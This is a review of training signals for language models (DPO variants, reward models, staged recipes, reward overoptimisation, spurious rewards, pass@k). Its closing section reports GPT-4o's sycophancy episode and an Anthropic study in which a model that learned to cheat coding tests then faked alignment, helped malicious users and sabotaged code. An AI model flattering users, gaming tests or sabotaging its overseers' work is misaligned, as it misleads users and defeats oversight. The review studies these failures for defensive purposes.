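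That is weaker evidence of equality than it sounds, because DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. A variant that varied as much would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected test, so the paper's claim that five runs give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference can't be right.

The variants also ran without individual tuning, and SimPO's settings look particularly unfavourable. With β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, the preferred response meets the margin only if its average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by 5. Its tokens would then typically be about 150 times as probable, a far larger difference than ordinary pairs of fluent responses have.

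The study has a single author and covers one model family, trained mostly on arithmetic. It gives developers good reason to start with plain DPO and to distrust small reported gains from new losses, but it doesn't show that the losses are interchangeable.

### Why a reward model can help when it adds no information

A developer with a fixed set of preference pairs and no other source of judgement can train on them directly with DPO, or fit a reward model to them and use it to label new responses. The second method often works better, even though everything the reward model has learned about the raters' preferences comes from the pairs, and generating more responses adds no information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why.

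They first confirm the puzzle in theory by proving that, under idealised conditions, both routes lead to the same policy, regardless of how many preference pairs there are or which responses those pairs cover.

They then reproduced the gap in an experiment that controls for more than most. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using the Pythia family of open research models. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same human comparisons, and both the online and offline versions used DPO. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new preference pair. After the same number of training steps, the online policy had a higher win rate than the offline one, as judged by GPT-4o. A round of online training also improved a policy that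 had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues test several explanations. One is the coverage problem that Raheja and Pochhi describe, in which stored pairs fail to restrain the policy on responses outside the set. They argue against it on the grounds that their online and offline runs used the same loss, with the same built-in restraint, and still differed. This argument isn't fully convincing, because DPO's restraint acts only on the responses in its pairs. Fresh pairs therefore apply it to the responses the policy currently writes, even if the formula stays the same.

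Another explanation is that extra examples make optimisation easier, even if they add no information. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, and the win rate hardly changed. The number of examples alone is therefore unlikely to matter, but the experiment didn't test whether fresher responses to the same prompts would help.

It is also possible that a reward model makes better use of varied data than a policy does. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with a narrow dataset, in which the fine-tuned starting model wrote all the responses and GPT-4o chose the winners. On this data, online training from the starting model did about as well as offline DPO, since both used the same kind of responses. But another round of online training from the DPO policy still improved the result.

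The reward model predicted held-out human choices more accurately than the policy's implicit reward did, and it selected better summaries when choosing among many. This explains why its labels are useful, but not why two networks trained from the same starting point on the same data differ.

Swamy and colleagues' answer is that judging is often simpler than writing. In a maze, checking a route only requires knowing where the walls and the goal are, whereas finding one requires the right turn at every junction. If networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples, the pairs may be enough to learn a good judge but too few to learn a good writer directly. Let L(π) be the log-likelihood of the raters' choices when the policy's implicit reward predicts them. The two routes then solve different problems:

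$$\text{directly:}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}L(\pi)\qquad\qquad\text{through a simple reward model:}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{simple}}}L(\pi)$$

Here Π contains every policy the network can represent, and Π_simple contains only those that are optimal for some simple reward. Fitting a simple reward model before training the policy rules out every policy outside Π_simple, which leaves fewer candidates to distinguish with the same preference pairs. The proof assumes that the second stage reaches the optimal policy exactly and that the best policy's implicit reward is simple.

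The main direct evidence that judging summaries is simple comes from varying the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Noise in the human labels could also explain why larger reward models did no better. In Stiennon and colleagues' work on the same task, however, larger reward models predicted people's choices somewhat better.

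The experiment with the narrow dataset is harder to interpret. The reward model made no difference on responses like those in the stored pairs, but it helped once the policy was producing different ones. Swamy and colleagues' account predicts this, but so does the simpler idea that training works best on a policy's current mistakes. They object to the simpler idea because the reward model's labels add no information to the pairs. But that objection assumes a learner that has already extracted everything it can from the pairs, and a real policy may have extracted much less after a pass or two of DPO.

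The puzzle isn't settled, but if this account is right, a separate reward model should have less of an advantage on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing one, such as assessing an unfamiliar medical claim. The account applies only when the reward model has learned from the same pairs as the policy. In the maths runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, the checker had the reference answers, so every verdict added new information and the account isn't needed to explain those gains.

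### Combining signals in stages

Developers of released models rarely use a single signal. The Allen Institute for AI trained its later OLMo models in the same stages as Tülu 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the developers replaced PPO with GRPO and no longer needed a reward model, probably because they had used it only to initialize PPO's critic.

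*Olmo 3* (2025) still applies supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order, to both its reasoning and chat models. The developers also trained a version by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

Researchers outside the institute have reused these stages. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which uses the first two, the recipe has 2.1 million supervised fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Requests with precise, checkable instructions make up about 28% of the pairs but less than 7% of the supervised examples, so the pairs give more weight to a skill in which responses can differ clearly.

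*WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting what data a model trained on, describes a rerun of all three training stages for the 7-billion-parameter chat model. The rerun consisted of two passes through the supervised examples, one pass through the preference pairs, and then 450 steps of GRPO with eight responses per prompt. The GRPO stage used separate upper and lower clipping limits, as in DAPO.

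A recipe's popularity doesn't prove that every stage is necessary. In Tülu 3, for example, the final stage barely raised the average score. Wiliński and colleagues found some evidence for putting supervised fine-tuning before DPO. On both of their models, DPO alone did no better than no training, and DPO after fine-tuning beat fine-tuning alone by only 3 to 4 points.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested the order of the later stages more directly, using online DPO throughout. They trained on maths with the answer checker, on chat requests with the reward model, or on both.

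| Training | Math500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 61.2 |
| Both in every batch | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone lowered the model's maths score by 12 points, and chat training after maths training erased its entire gain in maths. When chat training came first, the model kept most of the maths gain and had the best chat score. The researchers suggest that the chat score was highest in this order because Arena-Hard, the chat benchmark, itself contains maths and coding questions. Mixing both signals in every batch gave almost the full gain in maths and a better chat score than chat training alone.

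These results support the usual practice of leaving automatic checks until last, or at least of including them. However, the two-stage runs had more training in total, which may account for part of their lead in chat. All the runs started from the same model, so it's unclear how far the pattern extends.

### From the task to the signal

A developer's choice of training signal depends mainly on whether a program can check the answers, whether preference pairs already exist, whether the raters agree, and how many responses the developer can generate. The evidence is much better for some of these factors than for others, and none of the comparisons in this section tests what happens when raters want different things.

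When there is little evidence, a developer can run a small comparison. All of Li's runs together used about 235 GPU-hours and cost roughly $700. The test should use a model the same size as the one the developer intends to release, since Li's rankings at 1.5B and 3B didn't hold at 7B. It should also score answers independently of their format.

| Situation | What to try first | Strength of the evidence |
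|---|---|---|
| A program can check the answers | The check, applied to fresh responses, with GRPO or online DPO | Fairly strong for fresh over stored responses. Neither update rule is clearly better. |
| No program can check the answers, but a good reward model or judge exists | That judge, applied to fresh responses, with a correction for length | Moderate. The gains were large, but they come from one 8-billion-parameter model and automated evaluation. |
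| Only stored pairs exist, and there is compute to generate responses | A reward model fitted to the pairs, which then labels fresh responses | Moderate. Experiments on summarisation and general preference data agree, but the reason is disputed. |
| Only stored pairs exist, and generating responses is too expensive | Supervised fine-tuning on good responses, then plain DPO | Moderate for DPO as a default. Weak for the claim that its variants are no better. |
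| Generating responses is practical only in large batches | Semi-online DPO | Moderate for maths. For chat, the responses need refreshing every few steps. |
| The model has to handle both checkable and open-ended requests | Both signals in every batch, or chat first and checks last | Limited. One study tested this, with one starting model and one update rule. |
| Raters disagree about what is good | A separate signal for each known group, or a preference model with Nash learning if the groups are unknown | Strong in theory, thin in experiments. |

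## Checking what the trained model has learned to maximise

A rising training score means the policy is getting better at whatever the signal rewards. The curve looks the same whether the responses are improving or the policy is exploiting a weakness in the reward model, checker or rubric, so a developer needs evidence from outside the training signal. An audit can start with automated measurements throughout training and end with a person reading responses.

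### Comparing the training score with an independent one

As in the rubric experiments, a judge not used in training regularly scores the policy's answers to held-out prompts. Plotting this score and the training score against the policy's KL divergence from the reference model shows where the two scores start to diverge.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and called its scores the gold reward. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train and test smaller reward models, or proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and measured the gold reward of the results.

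As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas describe the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. With a larger b, the gains run out sooner. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. In an invented example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 1.79, at a KL divergence of about 20, and falls back to zero at about 148. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the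 starting policy because its slope approaches infinity there.

The gold reward falls only if the proxy's errors favour the kinds of responses optimisation moves towards, as when a reward model overrates long, repetitive answers. With only random noise, where the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, selecting responses for a high proxy score yields half the gain in gold reward that the proxy predicts, but the gold reward never drops. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which the true reward can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. Developers therefore have to plot the curve for their own run rather than assume it will rise and then fall.

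Gao and colleagues also found that larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, yet its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence from the starting policy, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. PPO reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a comparison of the two methods should plot the independent score against the training score rather than against KL divergence.

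The independent score can start falling almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO for 476 steps.

| Step | Training score | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

On the held-out set of only 84 questions, the number of right answers fell from 42 to 28. A larger test with 320 questions leaves little doubt that accuracy fell. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 changed in the other direction. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01 at step 45, so a developer who saw only that number might have thought the policy had hardly changed. GRPO code often averages KL divergence over tokens, so this figure may not be comparable with Gao and colleagues' figures for whole responses.

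### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a third loss for preference pairs. For each, they tried seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

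Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference, under all three losses. Runs with a weak restraint peaked after only a quarter of the data. Win rates fell least under IPO, with little or no decline for the largest model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the match is weak evidence for that formula.

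For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate. A fall in the likelihood of preferred responses wasn't a reliable sign either, because win rates at first improved as that likelihood fell, then worsened once it had fallen far enough. A developer using DPO therefore has to generate responses from several checkpoints and judge them.

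As described earlier, many policies fit the pairs equally well, and some of them favour responses that no pair contains. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to this. Their explanation is plausible and matches their small artificial example, but they didn't isolate it as the cause in the summarisation runs.

### How far a given amount of data can take the policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the allowed KL divergence, σ the standard deviation of true rewards across responses, and p the chance that any given response is relevant to a prompt. In their model, where true rewards follow a normal distribution, no policy can gain more than

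$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The number of comparisons limits how much the policy can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and they provide no information about any others. At best, the policy can pick the highest reward among the relevant responses. The maximum of N normal draws grows only like the square root of log N, so more data helps, but with diminishing returns. Each doubling of the comparisons raises the useful KL budget by about 0.7. Moving further from the reference than that budget allows brings no more gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

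Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to favour either. A straight line explained only 57.1%. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of stored responses, and leave tests with people and with policy training to future work. Since PPO uses KL divergence less efficiently than best-of-n, their budget is a poor guide to where a PPO run should stop.

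The plot is still needed when researchers collect new judgements during training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a proxy on an expert model's scores and updated it as the policy changed. Each update corrected the proxy, but the policy overoptimised against the new version within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more robust.

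### Controlling for length

An independent judge may have the same bias towards long answers as the training signal, in which case both scores rise as answers get longer. Comparing responses of similar length to the same prompt controls for this bias. Suppose the trained policy wins 60% of all comparisons with the starting model but only 50% of those between responses of similar length. The whole gain is then associated with longer responses, and someone has to decide whether the extra text is useful.

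Passing this test rules out only one exploit. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO's loss, and the policy still overoptimised, possibly more than before. The legal model's answers grew by 86 words on average and also gained citations and legal jargon, which a length correction would not penalise.

### Training on a meaningless reward

Even a real improvement on an independent test may have little to do with the reward. To check, a developer can repeat the run with a reward that carries no information, as a drug trial includes a placebo. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, with GRPO and five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

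| A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Its answer matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip says so | 21.4 |
| It contains an answer box with something in it | 13.8 |

Only the coin-flip reward carries no information. A wrong label is often close to the right one, so a response that matches it may contain mostly sound work. The model also has to finish a calculation to match any label.

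The gains from random and wrong rewards mostly disappeared with other models and on a newer test. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. On AIME 2025, a math competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Coin-flip rewards give every response an average advantage of zero, yet the model still improved. To explain this, Shao and colleagues point to a habit the model already had. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no means of running the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training on random rewards, over 90% of its answers contained code. Making the untrained model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points. The habit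 can't explain all of the improvement, because a reward for wrong labels still produced the full gain on MATH-500 when the researchers withheld it from any response containing Python.

Clipping could explain why random rewards strengthen a habit. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 90% has an upper limit of 108%, which it can never reach, so clipping never blocks an upward push. It does block downward pushes once the probability falls below 72%. A token that starts at 1% can reach both limits. Random pushes therefore tend to favour whatever the model already writes most often. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer improved results reliably, and scores rose or fell by chance across repeated runs. The first version of their paper left the mechanism open, but the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

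Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive a bound on the bias from clipping and argue that the bias is too small to teach the model anything useful. In their account, clipping makes the policy's outputs more predictable, which doesn't improve accuracy by itself. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so a peculiarity of Qwen2.5-Math wouldn't be enough to explain the effect either.

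A third explanation for the gains is contamination, meaning that benchmark problems were in the pre-training data, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that when shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network that it links to memorised answers. However, it treats any question that the model gets right only after training as leaked, which assumes much of what it is trying to explain.

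The starting score is also doubtful. Shao and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model was so sensitive to its prompt that irrelevant placeholder text could raise its accuracy considerably. Chen and colleagues cite a critique that attributes the reported gains to such evaluation artefacts and finds that random rewards can make reasoning worse. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the question is open, since the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations may each be partly true. Contamination would account well for the contrast between MATH-500 and AIME 2025, but not for gains in models that hadn't memorised the test.

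A developer can use the control without settling the dispute. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends adding such runs to future studies and testing several model families. The control should have the same prompts, number of steps and clipping as the real run. Prompts matter because, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports, random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math when the prompts were maths problems but barely changed its score on MATH when they were general chat requests. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, which was 7.7 more than the coin flip did. That difference only approximates what correct rewards contributed, because the two runs improved in different ways. With correct rewards, the model used code more often at first, then less often as it got better at reasoning in words.

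The success of random rewards does not show that accurate ones are unnecessary. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes claims that this kind of training tolerates noise. On a dataset with real errors, refinements such as dynamic sampling did no better than plain GRPO.

### Does training add ability or concentrate it?

A policy can become more accurate on average while losing the ability to solve some problems. The usual test for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table shows invented results for a model on two problems.

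| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 2% | 31% | 93% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that training on verifiable rewards generally makes a model more likely to find answers it could already reach. In their tests, trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. The base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and training often narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. Six popular algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new reasoning patterns.

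Wen and colleagues object that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. This matters a great deal when k is large. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. The trained model stayed ahead on their stricter count, described earlier, which also requires correct reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning. The researchers checked its reliability by hand, but any preference for the trained model's style would bias the result. Coding problems avoid some of this difficulty because a program is unlikely to pass good tests by luck. Wen and colleagues cite a study that found a trained model had a lasting advantage on recent coding problems.

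Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so nearly every solution is "already in" the base model. Suppose a problem takes three steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the problem once in a thousand attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 73% of the time. For anyone using the model this is a new ability, although one could also say that training only shifted probability towards an existing solution. The model could hardly have learned it through GRPO on the hard problem alone, because a group of eight attempts would almost always contain no right answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable order of training problems can take a model beyond its base.

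Some of the narrowing also depends on settings a developer can change. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that pass@k tended to fall during training on maths. Across three runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the upper clipping limit raised pass@32 and left average accuracy about the same. So Yue and colleagues have good evidence that common recipes narrow what a model can do, but weaker evidence that training on verifiable rewards necessarily does.

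The audit should therefore report pass@k next to average accuracy, with a k that reflects how people will use the model. A drop in pass@1,000 matters little to someone who takes the first answer, but more to a developer planning another round of training, because GRPO learns from rare successes. For open-ended requests, where no checker exists, counting distinct answers to the same prompt serves a similar purpose.

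### Reading the highest-scoring responses

Averages can hide an exploit that is still rare. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of responses correctly and the other 1% above all of them. Best-of-100 sampling then picks an overrated response 63% of the time. This is why *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy's accuracy among the best responses matters more than its overall accuracy. A person should read the responses with the highest training scores and those whose training and independent scores differ most.

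Shao and colleagues' work on code reasoning shows how to investigate a suspicious feature of a model's answers. They noticed Python in the answers, counted how often it appeared as training went on, and compared accuracy with and without it. They then encouraged or discouraged the use of Python to see whether the score changed. The same steps would work for flattery, invented citations or any other feature a reader notices. Encouraging or discouraging the feature is the most important step, because a feature that becomes more common during training may have nothing to do with the reward.

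### Two signals that defined the wrong "better"

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

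Adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings are added to the main reward with a weight below 0.6, the honest answer has the higher total. Above that weight, the flattering answer does, so training favours it.

OpenAI's offline tests and its trials with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The user trials were a poor independent check because people who rate agreeable answers highly are likely to prefer them in a trial too.

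*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) concerns automatic checks. The researchers gave a pre-trained model information about ways to pass coding tests without solving the task, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs. As expected, it learned to cheat. In situations unrelated to passing tests, it also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious users and try to sabotage code, including code for the study itself.

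Standard safety training with human feedback made the model behave well in ordinary chats, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent. Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. With the third, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This suggests that the misbehaviour had spread because the model associated cheating with bad intent.

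Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the study doesn't establish how often ordinary training leads to this outcome. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the link as general, on the grounds that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards whatever its evaluator can't detect. This is a better explanation of why cheating emerges than of why it spreads to unrelated behaviour. Still, a developer who finds an exploit should fix the check and then test the model on tasks where the exploit would be useless.
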